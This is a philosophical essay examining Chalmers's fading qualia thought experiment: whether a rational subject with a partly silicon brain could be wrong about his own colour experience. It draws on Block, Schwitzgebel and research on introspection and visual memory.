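Chalmers wrote in 1995 that Joe is wrong about *everything* he is experiencing. That is true only on the first row, and Chalmers's later account puts Joe on the second. There Joe is right about each quality he attends to, but wrong about how many qualities there are and how they compare with the ones he used to have. This is still a lot of error for someone who is thinking clearly and paying attention, and it is enough for the argument to work with. But because Joe's errors are about comparisons, the coherence premise has to be plausible for comparisons in particular, including those between very similar shades and between the present and the past.

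## Can a rational subject be wrong about nearly everything he experiences?

A man who waits for a train that left an hour ago is not irrational if he relied on a misprinted timetable. Likewise, Joe's mistakes about the shades he experiences and about his past don't by themselves show that anything is wrong with his thinking. Whether the rationality premise is true depends on what "rational" and "unimpaired" mean. They might mean that a person's beliefs fit together, that they respond properly to his evidence, or that his faculty for forming beliefs about his own experience works. Joe's beliefs fit together more or less by construction, but it is much less clear that he meets the other two standards.

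### Beliefs that fit together

Chalmers defends Joe's rationality partly by pointing out that nobody can find unusually poor inferences among his beliefs, or a psychiatric disorder that biases his reasoning. This follows from Joe being an isomorph of the original subject. If the original subject concludes that he could spot such bright uniforms even in fog, then drops the idea when a friend reminds him how thick fog can get, Joe does the same.

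Chalmers's later account of beliefs about experience complicates this slightly. On that account, when Joe thinks that two merged reds differ, he believes that a quality differs from itself, which sounds like a contradiction. But someone who doesn't know that the morning star and the evening star are the same planet can rationally believe that they differ. Joe's case is similar, since he picks out the same quality twice, by attending to two different players. In any case, the fault isn't in his reasoning, because if surgeons restored his lost shades, his beliefs would be consistent again without any change in how he reasons.

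### The evidence Joe has

If Joe's evidence about his experience consists only of how things strike him when he forms a judgment, then he responds to that evidence just as the original subject does. But one might think that an experience is itself evidence about what it is like. In that case, Joe has pale pink experiences all evening and keeps concluding that they are bright red, which is not a rational response to his evidence.

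A juror's file might contain a sealed letter that would clear the defendant but that the court forbids her to open. If she votes to convict, she is mistaken but not unreasonable, because she doesn't have the evidence inside the letter. Joe is in much the same position, since Chalmers describes him as out of touch with his experience and incapable of getting in touch. It therefore seems fairer to say that the pale pink is not part of Joe's evidence, and that he is rational.

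That answer protects the rationality premise but makes the coherence premise harder to defend. Jurors do convict innocent people when the decisive letter stays sealed, and nobody finds this hard to believe. Chalmers has to hold that a rational person's experience is never sealed off from their thinking in this way. This may be true, but it is a claim about experience and how it reaches thought. It doesn't follow from rationality, which concerns what people do with the evidence they can use.

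### Whether Joe's introspection works

Chalmers describes Joe as "suffering from no functional pathology" because, as an isomorph, Joe has processes that work as well as the original's.

Block objects that Joe's introspection doesn't work. A pink experience normally enables a person to judge that he sees pink. Joe's doesn't, and he would deny that the uniforms looked pink if someone suggested it. Block grants that Joe is normal if we consider only which states cause which, but not if we also consider what his experiences are like. Block sees no reason that both sides could accept for preferring the purely causal standard. He suspects that Chalmers prefers it because Chalmers is already a functionalist, in which case the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Mogensen finds this complaint understandable and agrees that Chalmers's assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis, though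 he wouldn't be surprised if they could be given one.

By Block's standard, the coherence premise is close to a truism, since a person whose experiences reliably lead him to true beliefs about them can't be massively wrong about them. But Joe then counts as impaired, so the rationality premise is false. By the causal standard, Joe is unimpaired by construction, and the coherence premise becomes the claim that no conscious subject with normal processing is massively wrong about his experience, whatever his brain is made of.

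Block's charge of circularity is slightly too strong against the causal version. The claim applies only to conscious subjects, so it allows for an unconscious Robot and for isomorphs with inverted colours. Someone could accept it and still reject organizational invariance, so Chalmers needs his other premises too. Block does show that the word "pathology" gives the claim no support. People who think that neurons matter to experience will expect normal processing to be compatible with broken introspection, and calling such a subject healthy won't persuade them otherwise.

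### Looking for a neutral definition

Chalmers could replace "pathology" with a list of the conditions known to make people wrong about their experience, such as distraction and self-deception. Block considers this and asks why Joe's condition isn't on the list. It would be if the list ended with "and anything else that makes introspection unreliable". A closed list avoids that problem, since both sides can check that Joe has none of the conditions on it.

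With a closed list, the coherence premise has to be a generalization from people with ordinary brains. Block uses a theory he doesn't take seriously to show why it is difficult to extend that generalization to Joe. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose propose that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes in the skeleton of a cell. Whenever a person has described her experience correctly, her microtubules were in place, so a believer in the theory can accept all the evidence for the reliability of introspection and still expect Joe, who has lost half of his microtubules, to be wrong. Someone who thinks that living neurons matter can do the same. Normal processing and normal tissue have always occurred together, so we can't determine from familiar cases which of them keeps people right about their experience.

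Chalmers says we should take dancing qualia no more seriously than the idea that the world came into being five minutes ago, although neither idea is contradictory. Block uses a similar hypothesis against him. If Block texts himself that he has run out of milk, the text is evidence that he used to have some. It would be misleading evidence if the world were a fraction of a second old, and the absurdity of that idea doesn't make it impossible. This doesn't weaken Chalmers's argument much, because he claims only that Joe is implausible. A forged text would be a closer comparison. Nobody has any reason to think the world is new, but surgeons have replaced part of what used to produce Joe's reports with something designed to produce the same reports.

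Impairment can also be defined as being worse at something. This definition also seems neutral, and it fits memory loss and depression well. Joe recognizes faces, argues about the referee and sorts paint samples as well as the original does. He is worse only at knowing what his own experience is like. If this counts as an ability, the definition supports Block. It would be odd for Chalmers to deny that it counts, given how much he thinks a rational subject should be able to do with it.

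In *When visual metacognition fails*, Michel, Gao and colleagues use a distinction that looks more promising, between two ways the brain's monitoring of its own states can go wrong. In an *input failure*, the monitoring system receives noisy, corrupted or incomplete signals. In a *computation failure*, the system processes its signals badly. Suppose introspection is impaired when either kind of failure occurs. Joe's monitoring system computes exactly as the original's does, so there is no computation failure. The signals it receives are also the same, pulse for pulse.

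It is harder to say whether these signals are "corrupted". If a gauge meant to show the temperature of a cellar were connected to the kitchen by mistake, an engineer who examined only the wire and the gauge would find nothing wrong. The reading would still be wrong, because it would have nothing to do with the cellar. An opponent of Chalmers will say that the chips have done something similar to Joe, whose monitoring system receives the signals that go with bright red although his experience is pale pink. To settle whether she is right, we would have to compare the signals with Joe's experience as well as with the original subject's signals, which brings us back to Block's two standards.

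The most promising repair relies on explanation rather than a definition of impairment. In every known case where people are wrong about their experience, something in their processing has changed. Michel and colleagues sort these cases by three faults in how information flows: the brain has filled in a missing signal, failed to form an expectation to compare the signal with, or failed to update its beliefs. Since processing is enough to explain every known failure of introspection, it is reasonable to expect introspection to be intact where processing is. An opponent can answer that nobody has ever changed the material while keeping the processing fixed, so the pattern doesn't cover Joe. That is a good answer, but it adds a cause of error that nobody has ever had to invoke. The repair therefore gives the coherence premise a little support without begging the question.

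Block's own research method gives Chalmers a little more support. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block describes how one might look for the neural basis of experience by starting from clear cases, in which subjects are completely confident and we have no reason to doubt their authority. Block therefore accepts that people have authority over their experience unless there is a reason to doubt it. Joe is completely confident, and the only reason to doubt him is that half of his brain is silicon. The strength of that reason depends on how likely one already thought it was that the material matters. Someone undecided about organizational invariance should therefore be somewhat undecided about Joe's authority too.

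### People who don't notice that they have lost their sight

Patients with Anton syndrome are completely blind, usually after a stroke has damaged the visual areas on both sides of the brain, and don't realize it. Michel and colleagues describe one who mistook a comb in front of him for a small exercise book. When a doctor suggested that the image might come from his memory, he insisted that he could see it. Chalmers replies that such patients are not fully rational. Their belief-forming mechanisms are damaged, and a person in that state might equally believe that he is Napoleon, whereas Joe doesn't confabulate. Block considers patients who deny that one side of their body is paralysed. He concedes that they are irrational in some way, since they try to walk and fall over, but he thinks perception and thought are distinct enough that a person's reasoning could be intact while cut off from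 his experience. Mogensen imagines a Joe who has lost all his visual experience, and asks why he should be much harder to accept than people with Anton syndrome, who actually exist. Chalmers's reply fits the patient with the comb better than it fits some others. According to Michel and colleagues, some patients simply deny that they are blind without inventing objects, and broader cognitive deficits may not always contribute to their unawareness. It is not clear what these patients experience. If the man with the comb was having a vivid mental image of an exercise book, he was wrong about where the image came from but right that he was having a visual experience.

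Less dramatic cases threaten the coherence premise more, because the people in them are plainly sane. Some patients who lose half of their visual field after a stroke don't notice. Estimates of the proportion range from 19 to 88 per cent, partly because researchers tested patients at different times. One study that found 62 per cent had excluded people with psychiatric disorders. Among 153 people whose central vision had deteriorated with age, 56 per cent were unaware of blind areas, some of them as wide as a hand at arm's length. Many of the stroke patients accept the loss once a doctor demonstrates it.

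The patients most like Joe are those who have lost their colour vision. One man said that all the coloured objects he was shown were greyish. When doctors told him he had lost his colour vision, he was astonished and blamed the lighting. He said he didn't mind eating colourless food because you just know what colour food is. He realized what had happened only as his colour vision returned over the next two months.

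This man lost all his colour experience without noticing the change, so Joe's belief that nothing has changed is not so extraordinary. But the man said that things looked grey. He was right about his experience at the time and wrong only about how it compared with the past. Joe, by contrast, says that things look bright red and full of subtle variation. People who don't notice a blind area also make a smaller mistake than Joe's, since most of them probably have no belief about that part of the visual field and assume that their sight is as good as ever. Michel and colleagues explain such cases by the lack of an error signal. When the brain monitors vision, they say, "no news is good news". Failing to notice that something is missing is easier to understand than registering hundreds of distinctions that aren't there.

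These patients can also discover their mistake when they bump into things or fail a test they expected to pass. Joe would pass every test of his eyesight for the rest of his life.

### Why Joe is worse off than a brain in a vat

Suppose surgeons remove a woman's brain while she is asleep and keep it alive in a vat, where a computer sends it the signals it would have received at a basketball game. She believes that she is sitting on a hard seat in a crowd and that the home side is losing. Nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false, yet they fit together, she responds sensibly to her evidence, and her mind works normally. Hardly anyone would call her irrational, so rationality doesn't in general protect a person against massive error.

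Joe is right about the crowd, the seat, the score and the bright red uniforms but wrong about how all of it feels to him, whereas this woman is wrong about the game but right about how it feels to her. We should be careful about inferring from her rationality that Joe is rational too, because she shares both her experiences and her processing with someone who is really at the game. If we call her rational because her beliefs fit her experiences, that reason doesn't apply to Joe. If we call her rational because her processing is in order, it does. We can't use the vat case to decide between these explanations, for the same reason that we couldn't use the familiar cases.

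If Joe does qualify but his errors are still harder to believe in than hers, it must be because people have an authority over their own experience that they don't have over basketball games. This leaves open what kind of authority would be enough to explain the difference.

People are usually right about their experience, but that isn't enough to show that a rational subject couldn't be wrong about nearly all of it. People with good eyesight are also usually right about what is in front of them, and that doesn't make the woman in the vat impossible. Reliability in normal conditions is compatible with massive error in abnormal ones, such as having a brain that is half silicon.

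Infallibility about one's own experiences would be more than enough to rule out Joe's case, but people aren't infallible about them. Chalmers treats only beliefs of the form "I am having *this*" as infallible, and Joe gets those right.

The remaining idea is that introspection is direct. The computer can deceive the woman because her beliefs about the game depend on outside signals that it controls. If nothing comes between a person and her own experience, a deceiver has nowhere to interfere. Michel and colleagues reject a similar picture, on which introspection simply translates experience into belief. In their view, to notice that her experience has changed, a person has to recall what it used to be like, compare it with what it is like now, and draw a conclusion, and she can go wrong at any of these stages. This seems right about Joe's belief that nothing has changed. Like everyone, he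 relies on memory to know what his experience was like last week, and an error there is no stranger than the woman's errors about the game.

Directness is more plausible for experiences that a person is having at the same time. Suppose Joe compares two players standing next to each other in slightly different reds. He doesn't need to remember anything or know what other people see. If any belief that goes beyond "I am having *this*" is safe from a deceiver, it should be his belief about whether the two reds look the same to him. An opponent will answer that something comes between the experience and the belief even in an ordinary person. A brain takes time to compare two colours, and signals have to travel from the areas that process colour to those that support judgement. If the experience depends only on activity at the start of that route, Schwitzgebel's crude model of the introspecting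 module applies, and a deceiver has somewhere to interfere.

Chalmers can avoid this only if experience is tied to the whole route, including the point at which the information becomes available for judgement. Otherwise, Joe is possible in roughly the way the woman in the vat is. He is still harder to believe in, because the opponent has to accept that two reds can look exactly alike to a man who is staring at both, comparing them carefully, and sure that they look different to him.

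## Does experience always match what a subject is aware of?

Chalmers bases the coherence premise on a general claim about experience and thought, not a special one about comparing colours. He thinks that the two match wherever we can check, and that Joe would break this pattern. But all our evidence for the pattern comes from people who, unlike Joe, have ordinary brains.

### Awareness and the structure of experience

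In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers uses "consciousness" for experience and defines "awareness" without mentioning experience. Information is in a subject's awareness if it is directly available for controlling behaviour in general, and for report if the subject has language. A driver who sees brake lights ahead can slow down or warn her passenger, so information about the lights is in her awareness. Her pupils also adjust to the glare, but she can't tell anyone by how much, so the size of the adjustment is not in her awareness.

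Chalmers says that in familiar cases, experience comes with corresponding information that is available for report and control, and information available in this way seems to come with a corresponding experience. The two also match in structure. The colours that people experience vary along three dimensions (hue, saturation and intensity), and the visual system analyses light along three axes. Every difference between two colour experiences corresponds to a difference the person can report. If one object looks to the left of another, the brain represents that too. A more intense emotion has a greater effect on later processing. Chalmers calls this correspondence the *principle of structural coherence*. Using this principle, someone who knew only how a brain processes information could work out the structure of the person's experience, though not what seeing red is like.

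Joe's case badly violates the principle that experience matches awareness. He is still aware of a thousand shades, because awareness is a matter of functional organization, but he experiences only a few.

*Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* (Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, 1998) argues that organizational invariance does not follow from coherence, because more than one experience can match the same cognitive state. A man with an inverted spectrum, for example, has as many colours as anyone else, arranged in the same way. The inference the paper rejects starts from the assumption that cognitive states are functional, so that two isomorphs share all of them. If the isomorphs' experiences differed, at least one of them would have experiences that did not match his own cognition, which coherence forbids. But coherence only limits which experiences can accompany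 a cognitive state, without narrowing them to exactly one as invariance does.

That is a good reply about inverted qualia, but it doesn't cover absent qualia. Robot has all the original subject's awareness. If it were a law that awareness always brings a corresponding experience, Robot would be conscious, and nobody would need to imagine replacing neurons one at a time. An opponent would reject such a law. The coherence premise is weaker because it applies only to conscious subjects.

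| Claim, taken as a law | Could Robot lack experience? | Could an isomorph's colours be inverted? | Could Joe exist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experience and awareness always go together | no | yes | no |
| If a rational subject is conscious, his experience roughly fits his awareness | yes | yes | no |
| Organizational invariance | no | no | no |

Someone who thinks that Robot has no experience can accept the middle row. The row becomes an argument against her view only when combined with the series of replacements.

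Van Heuveln and colleagues also object to the dancing qualia argument, in which switching a man from a living visual cortex to a silicon one turns his red experience blue without his noticing. They argue that an experience can change without the subject experiencing the change. The body with the living cortex and the body with the silicon one are different physical systems, so one having a red experience and the other a blue one doesn't show that either goes through a change it ought to notice. They add that noticing a change plausibly requires recollecting the earlier experience. Whether or not this objection defeats the dancing qualia argument, it doesn't affect Joe's case, because he is a single system comparing two reds that are in front of him at the same time.

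### What the familiar cases support

Chalmers grants that experience often fades in ordinary life, as when a person falls asleep, and that it presumably gets fainter as one goes back along the evolutionary line from people to trilobites. But in these cases functioning fades too. A drowsy man doesn't believe that he is wide awake and having intense experiences. He may believe it if he starts to dream, but then he very likely is having intense experiences. A dog's colour experience is poorer than ours, and the dog is also worse at telling colours apart. Joe's case is different because his experience fades while his functioning stays the same.

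Drowsiness is better evidence than the dog or the trilobite, because people know about it from their own case. The only reason to think that a dog's colour experience is poor is that its colour discrimination is poor, so the dog can illustrate the principle but can't test it, and the same is true of the trilobite.

The evidence from people is much better, and it counts heavily against one rival to Chalmers's view, on which nothing keeps experience and judgement together. Suppose that, as a result, one person in ten is badly wrong about his own experience. If we could somehow check a hundred people, the chance that none of them was badly wrong would be 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. Chalmers says we have little reason to think consciousness so "ill-behaved", and against this rival he is plainly right.

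But his opponent needn't hold it. Here are two other hypotheses:

- *The functional view.* Functional organization fixes experience, and experience fits awareness in any system with the right organization.
- *The neural view.* Activity in living neurons fixes experience. In a normal brain the same activity also leads to accurate judgements about it.

Both hypotheses predict that all hundred people will be right, so finding that they are doesn't change the odds between them. Someone who began by thinking the hypotheses equally likely should still think so after a million cases, because each of the million people has living neurons as well as normal processing. Block's objection about pathology depended on the same gap in the evidence. The neural view is also a strict regularity, and it predicts that Joe will be wrong.

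It is hard to say what evidence would distinguish the two hypotheses. A direct experiment would change what a person's brain is made of while keeping their functioning exactly the same. Both hypotheses predict that the person would say the same things as before, so the evidence would have to be indirect.

Chalmers's discussion of dancing qualia bears indirectly on this question. The molecules in a brain change all the time while the jobs they do stay the same. If experience depended on such details, it could be shifting constantly without anyone noticing. This is a problem for anyone who ties experience to fine physical detail, but less so for someone who ties it to living neurons as a broad kind, since a neuron with new molecules is still a living neuron. That person would still have to explain why the boundary falls there and not at a narrower or wider kind.

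Comparing different disturbances of the brain might also help decide between the neural and functional views. If people lost experience when one particular chemical ran low, but kept it through equally serious disruptions that left the chemical alone, that would favour the neural view. If instead cells with very different chemistry supported similar experiences whenever they had similar connections, defenders of the neural view would have to keep adding to their list of suitable materials, and the functional view would look better. Even then, all the suitable materials might be biological.

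Researchers also find out what people experience mainly by asking them. If someone's experience differed from his judgement about it, but nothing he said showed this, his case would be recorded as one in which the two matched. Block calls this the methodological puzzle of consciousness research. Suppose that a patient's brain shows the activity that usually goes with seeing a face, but he says he sees none. He may have the experience but be unable to access it. Or the activity may not be sufficient for experience, which may also require the mechanisms of access that he lacks. Chalmers himself, in a 1998 passage that Block quotes, treats availability for report as the primary criterion of consciousness, and says that once a neural marker diverges from it "all bets are off".

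The problem isn't quite that bad, because people's judgements can conflict with one another, as they did for the man who learned from his doctors that he had lost his colour vision. Block also argues that scientists needn't take reports as the final word and can choose whichever theory best explains all the data, including data about brains. He compares this with measuring the moon's diameter. Every estimate contains error, and astronomers can study that error only by making more measurements, but they still manage to model it well. It seems reasonable to hope that researchers can do the same with experience. But they partly rely on the coherence premise when they decide what to count as an observation, so they haven't simply observed that it is true.

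### Why should the two match at all?

If we knew why experience fits awareness, we might be able to tell whether the fit extends to Joe. Chalmers can't explain the fit from the physical facts alone, because he finds an unconscious isomorph conceivable. He thinks structural coherence isn't logically necessary, so it has to follow from the laws connecting the physical world with experience.

Chalmers doesn't think coherence is a basic law, because it involves high-level notions such as awareness, and he suggests a more basic principle that might explain it. An *information space* is a set of possible states with a pattern of differences among them, such as the thousand shades that a person's colour system can register. A brain physically embodies the space when those differences affect what happens further along a causal pathway, such as what the person says. Chalmers noticed that the same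 space seems to appear in experience, where the person's colours differ from one another in the same pattern. His *double-aspect* principle is that information, or at least some of it, has both a physical aspect and an experiential one. If that is right, experience and awareness have the same structure because both get it from the same information.

The principle would imply that Joe experiences a thousand shades, because his chips and neurons embody the thousand shades and pass the differences on. But it would imply the same about Robot, which would make the fading qualia argument unnecessary. Chalmers calls the principle speculative, and one of his reasons for it is that organizational invariance requires some organizational property for experience to depend on. Using the principle to support a premise in the argument for invariance would therefore be circular.

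Someone who thinks that experience is a kind of neural activity can explain this match differently. Activity in a person's visual cortex is her experience of red, and it causes her to judge that she sees red. If something else caused the same judgement, she could make it without having the experience. On this explanation, ordinary people are right about their experience because it causes their judgements, and Joe is wrong because chips now cause his.

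This account is better in one respect than what Chalmers can offer, because it explains why people are right about their experience without adding a law for the purpose. (A functionalist who identifies experience with what a state does has an equally simple explanation, and it supports Chalmers's conclusion, but Chalmers rejects the identification.) Chalmers would answer that every fundamental theory has to take some laws as basic, and that a law about organization is simpler than the same law with an added clause about neurons. That may be right, but the gain in simplicity is small, and a dualist who finds Joe plausible could reasonably give it up.

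### An introspector that reads a signal

In Schwitzgebel's 2010 model of the neural explanation, an introspecting module reads a signal from the visual cortex. If surgeons change the experience but not the signal, the module gives the same report as before. The module is still working properly, and it would be surprising if it detected the change. Schwitzgebel compares this case with a brain in a vat, because in both the designer has chosen the one change that the faculty can't detect.

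One could object that ordinary failures to notice differ from Joe's. A person who misses a change in a photograph could have found it by looking in the right place, whereas nothing Joe does will ever reveal that his reds have merged. Schwitzgebel has a point when he says he doesn't see why that should make the case less plausible, since Chalmers set up the thought experiment so that Joe can't find out.

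Schwitzgebel admits that the model is too simple. It makes Joe's case unsurprising only if experience is complete before the signal leaves the visual cortex, and whether that is true is a further question.

Schwitzgebel's other argument starts from a disagreement about ordinary experience and involves no surgery. Some people say that their experience at any moment is full of detail, including a wide field of colours and shapes, sounds, pressure, and the feel of their shoes. Others say that they experience only the one or few things they are attending to, so they don't experience their feet until somebody mentions them. Schwitzgebel thinks that the two groups mean the same thing by "experience" and that their experiences are not radically different. If so, at least one group is radically wrong about its own experience, although its members are sane and have thought about the matter carefully.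 The error could arise because checking whether you are experiencing your feet may produce the experience, much as opening a refrigerator turns on the light.

If the people who report sparse experience are right, those who report rich experience are in something like Joe's position, since they claim detail that isn't there. This is probably the best real example of the kind of error Chalmers thinks incredible, but it differs from Joe's case. The unattended detail isn't fully available to these people either, so their experience could match their awareness even if they were wrong about how much they experience. Joe's experience doesn't match his awareness at all, and he is wrong about particular shades that he is looking straight at.

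### How much people see in a glance

Psychologists have studied the dispute about richness since 1960, when George Sperling showed people a grid of letters, typically three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all or almost all the letters, but they could name only about four. Sperling then played a tone just after the grid had gone, high for the top row, medium for the middle and low for the bottom, and people could name all or almost all the letters in that row. Since they couldn't know in advance which row it would be, someone who named three of the four letters must have had about nine of the twelve available when the tone sounded. *Visual memory*, a 2026 review, explains that this information decays quickly once the letters have gone.

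Landman and colleagues (2003) found the same pattern with shapes. Subjects saw eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then eight rectangles again, with a line pointing to one of them. They had to say whether that rectangle had turned. The researchers estimated how many rectangles a subject was keeping track of, with a correction for guessing. A common version of this estimate multiplies the number of items by the difference between the rate of correct "yes" answers and the rate of false ones. By this estimate, someone who says "yes" for 75 per cent of the rectangles that turned and 25 per cent of those that didn't is keeping track of four of the eight.

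| When the line appeared | Rectangles tracked, out of 8 |
| --- | --- |
| With the second set | about 4 |
| During the blank, up to 1.5 seconds after the first set had gone | between 6 and 7 |
| With the first set | almost 8 |

Block accepts the subjects' reports that they experience the specific shapes of nearly all the items. But *working memory*, the small store that feeds reasoning and report, has room for about four, so he concludes that experience "overflows" access. He adds that the subjects aren't just relying on an image lingering in the eye. In a later study with up to 32 items, a flash of light early in the blank removed an advantage that came from the retina. A flash about a second after the array had no effect, but a patterned image at that point cut performance to the level of working memory.

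The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache give the refrigerator-light reply. The brain holds a lot of information that would become conscious if the person attended to it, but little of it does. People mistake what they could become conscious of for what they are conscious of. They think they see every letter because whichever one they check is there.

*"Normal" Hallucinations and Attention* describes a modified version of Sperling's task that gives this reading some support. Arien Mack and colleagues gave people a main task with four circles in the corners of the screen, and on a few trials asked them to report letters in the middle. On the 101st trial there were no letters, but when asked for them, most people entered some. The researchers argued that if people had experienced everything in that brief visual memory, they would have experienced the absence of letters. That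 may be right, but after a hundred trials some people may have guessed because the experimenters had asked for an answer. Others may have had an experience as of letters, in which case they reported their experience correctly even though there were no letters on the screen.

Two recent papers count against Block's view, though not decisively. In a preregistered study, *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025) showed 101 participants a ring of letters for a quarter of a second. Either a quarter of a second or eight seconds after the ring vanished, participants had to say where a named letter had been and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers adjusted the number of letters so that everyone was right about half the time. Participants could handle more letters at the short delay, as Sperling's work would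 suggest. But their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better at the long delay, when they were relying on working memory (a difference of 0.47 standard deviations). Comay and colleagues conclude that the brief, large store holds information that is less consciously accessible. They had also expected people to be overconfident about the brief store, as they would be if they were inflating a poor experience into a rich one, but in the planned analysis confidence was slightly lower at the short delay.

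A defender of overflow can accept all of this, because the experiment measures how well people can judge their own answers. That is a form of access, and Block claims that experience exceeds access. Comay and colleagues assume that this kind of self-knowledge indicates consciousness, which is more or less the point in dispute.

Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, question whether the subjects ever claimed to see so much. Early researchers relied on subjects' casual remarks. When later researchers let subjects in Sperling's and Landman's tasks say they had seen something *partially*, the subjects reported partial and generic experiences, such as a ring of rectangles of some sort. Other work suggests that people know their vision gets blurrier away from the centre. Kim and Chong conclude that experience may be less rich, and people's abilities better, than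 researchers assumed, so the two could match.

The three readings have quite different consequences for coherence.

| Reading of Sperling's experiment | What people experience | Does it fit what they can access? | Are they right about it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overflow | nearly every letter, in its specific shape | not if access means working memory | yes |
| Refrigerator light | a few letters | yes | no, they think they see more |
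| Partial awareness | many letters vaguely, a few in detail | yes | yes |

Partial awareness fits Chalmers's view best, but overflow is compatible with it too. He defines awareness in terms of available information, and every letter is available in the sense that the person could have named it if a tone had cued it in time. Block concedes that the letters are accessible in this sense. The refrigerator-light reading is more awkward for Chalmers because it implies that ordinary, attentive people are wrong about how much they experience. But such a person can't name most of the letters she thinks she saw, whereas Joe can name every shade.

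None of these readings describes anyone like Joe. In overflow, people experience more than they can use, which is the opposite of Joe's case. Blindsight is closer. People with this condition have damage to the main visual area of the brain and can guess the shape or movement of things they say they can't see. They can discriminate more than they experience, but unlike Joe, they don't claim to have an experience they lack. Kim and Chong also report that blindsight seems to disappear when researchers replace "seen" and "not seen" with a four-point scale, which suggests that these people have weak conscious vision and describe it cautiously. Kim and Chong admit that their approach can't test claims about experience that has no connection with function. They also assume that consciousness is closely tied to measurable functions, so the match they find is slightly weaker evidence than it would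 otherwise be.

*Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) describes overflow as an actively debated topic, with theorists still disagreeing even about how the evidence could apply. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) concludes that no single behavioural experiment currently resolves the debate.

### What theories of experience imply about Joe

How people interpret these experiments depends a good deal on where they think experience comes from. According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, signals first travel from lower visual areas to higher ones. The higher areas then send signals back, the lower ones send them forward again, and this loop strengthens the response. Lamme proposes to count the looping activity as conscious, even when the person denies seeing anything. Block notes that Lamme doesn't claim to have proved this. Lamme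 thinks it is the only way to make the study of consciousness scientific, since people's reports can conflict. He gives the example of a patient with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres who says he can't see something on his left but draws it with his left hand.

*Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition* (Brown, 2014) describes the *higher-order-thought* theory, on which a person consciously sees red because she has a thought-like state that represents her as seeing red. What the experience is like for her depends on this inner access to her own mind. Higher-order theories of this kind nearly guarantee the coherence premise, because if Joe has the inner state that represents him as seeing bright red, then seeing bright red is what it is like for him. An opponent could say that silicon can't support such states, but then she would be denying the same-judgement premise, or something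 very close to it.

On Lamme's theory, experience need not match what a subject is aware of. If feedback loops in the visual cortex are enough for experience, introspection is a later process that uses their output, much as in Schwitzgebel's model. A person could then have an experience without reporting it, or report one when something other than the loops had produced the signal.

But Joe's reds would fade only if something happened to the loops, and his chips send signals backwards and forwards exactly as his neurons did. If experience is the looping, regardless of what carries it out, then Joe's visual experience stays as vivid as the original subject's, and Robot has it too. If only loops of living cells count, Joe's experience fades without the front of his brain registering the change. Chalmers's opponent therefore needs a reason to think that silicon would make introspection fail,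 as well as evidence that introspection can fail. The experiments on seeing at a glance can't provide that reason, because all the participants had brains made of neurons.

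## What the subject's own reports can show

In a popular retelling of the fading qualia argument, a patient's own reports settle whether silicon supports experience. Surgeons replace his neurons with silicon a few at a time and ask him after each operation whether things still look the same. He always says yes. The retelling concludes that his experience hasn't faded, because he would have noticed if it had.

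Schwitzgebel's December 2022 blog post *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* reduces the argument to two premises. If consciousness would disappear during gradual replacement, you would notice it, and you wouldn't notice it. Therefore it would not disappear. Stephen Downes's summary of the argument credits Chalmers with the words "you would notice it", but they are Schwitzgebel's paraphrase. The premises can express two different arguments, depending on why we accept them.

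### Why the patient's word proves nothing

The popular argument wrongly treats the patient's answer as evidence that his experience is intact. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely on the first than on the second. Because the chips preserve his functional organization, he will say that nothing has changed whether his experience is as vivid as ever or has faded almost to nothing. He will still say it when his last neuron has been replaced and he is in Robot's condition, whether or not Robot is conscious. Interviewing him repeatedly wouldn't help, because anyone who knew what he would have said without the surgery could predict his answers.

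Chalmers infers what Joe will say from the fact that Joe is an isomorph, rather than relying on the patient's answer. He then argues that it would be very odd for a clear-headed, conscious person to say it and be wrong. This argument requires no interviews and no patient. It would apply even if Joe had been half silicon all his life and so had no change to notice.

In the dancing qualia experiment, a switch swaps a neural circuit for a silicon one. Chalmers himself sees "no point performing the experiment", since he knows that he would report a constant shade of red. But he also predicts that the experiment would leave him more convinced that organization determines experience, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. That can't be right, because his opponent predicts the same report and hearing it should therefore not change either's view. The experiment could show that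 the chip does the neurons' job, because if Chalmers reported that a red apple had turned blue, the circuit would not be an isomorph.

### Trusting Joe but not Robot

Schwitzgebel objects to Chalmers's own argument as well as the popular one. The argument is meant for a reader who is unsure whether silicon can support experience, since someone who already believes that a silicon brain would be conscious doesn't need it. This reader doesn't simply believe Robot when it raves about the bright uniforms, yet Chalmers asks her to find it incredible that Joe could be wrong when he says the same thing. Schwitzgebel thinks it is unstable to distrust Robot but believe intermediate subjects such as Joe, unless the reader has some reason to treat them differently.

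In October 2024 Schwitzgebel sharpened the objection in a second post with the same title. Suppose the row has a hundred stages, and that anyone who thinks Robot is unconscious should think the same of stage 60, but not necessarily of stage 55. The reader doubts what stage 60 says about its experience for the same reason she doubts Robot. Stage 55 differs only slightly from stage 60 and says the same things, so it isn't clear why she should be confident that it is right. She could start with Chalmers, whom she trusts, and extend that trust along the row, or start with Robot and extend her distrust the other way. Schwitzgebel sees nothing in the set-up that favours either.

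Proving that introspection is infallible wouldn't help. On some views, a properly formed judgement about an experience contains that experience, so it can't be wrong. If so, the reader would conclude that Robot isn't introspecting, only making the sounds that people make when they introspect. She would then have to ask whether Joe is introspecting or doing what Robot does.

Chalmers therefore needs a relevant difference between Joe and Robot, and there are three obvious candidates.

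Joe still has living neurons, but whether they give us reason to trust his reports depends on where they are. If his visual areas are silicon and the areas that judge his experience are alive, Schwitzgebel's model of the introspecting module applies, and Joe would not notice the loss. If the judging areas are silicon, we may doubt that he is introspecting. If every area that produces and judges his colour experience is alive, we have good reason to trust him about colours, but no reason to think that his colours have faded. Chalmers's argument would be stronger if experience faded very early, while Joe was still nearly all neurons. Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to assume that it would, and he doubts that introspection would reliably catch the loss even then.

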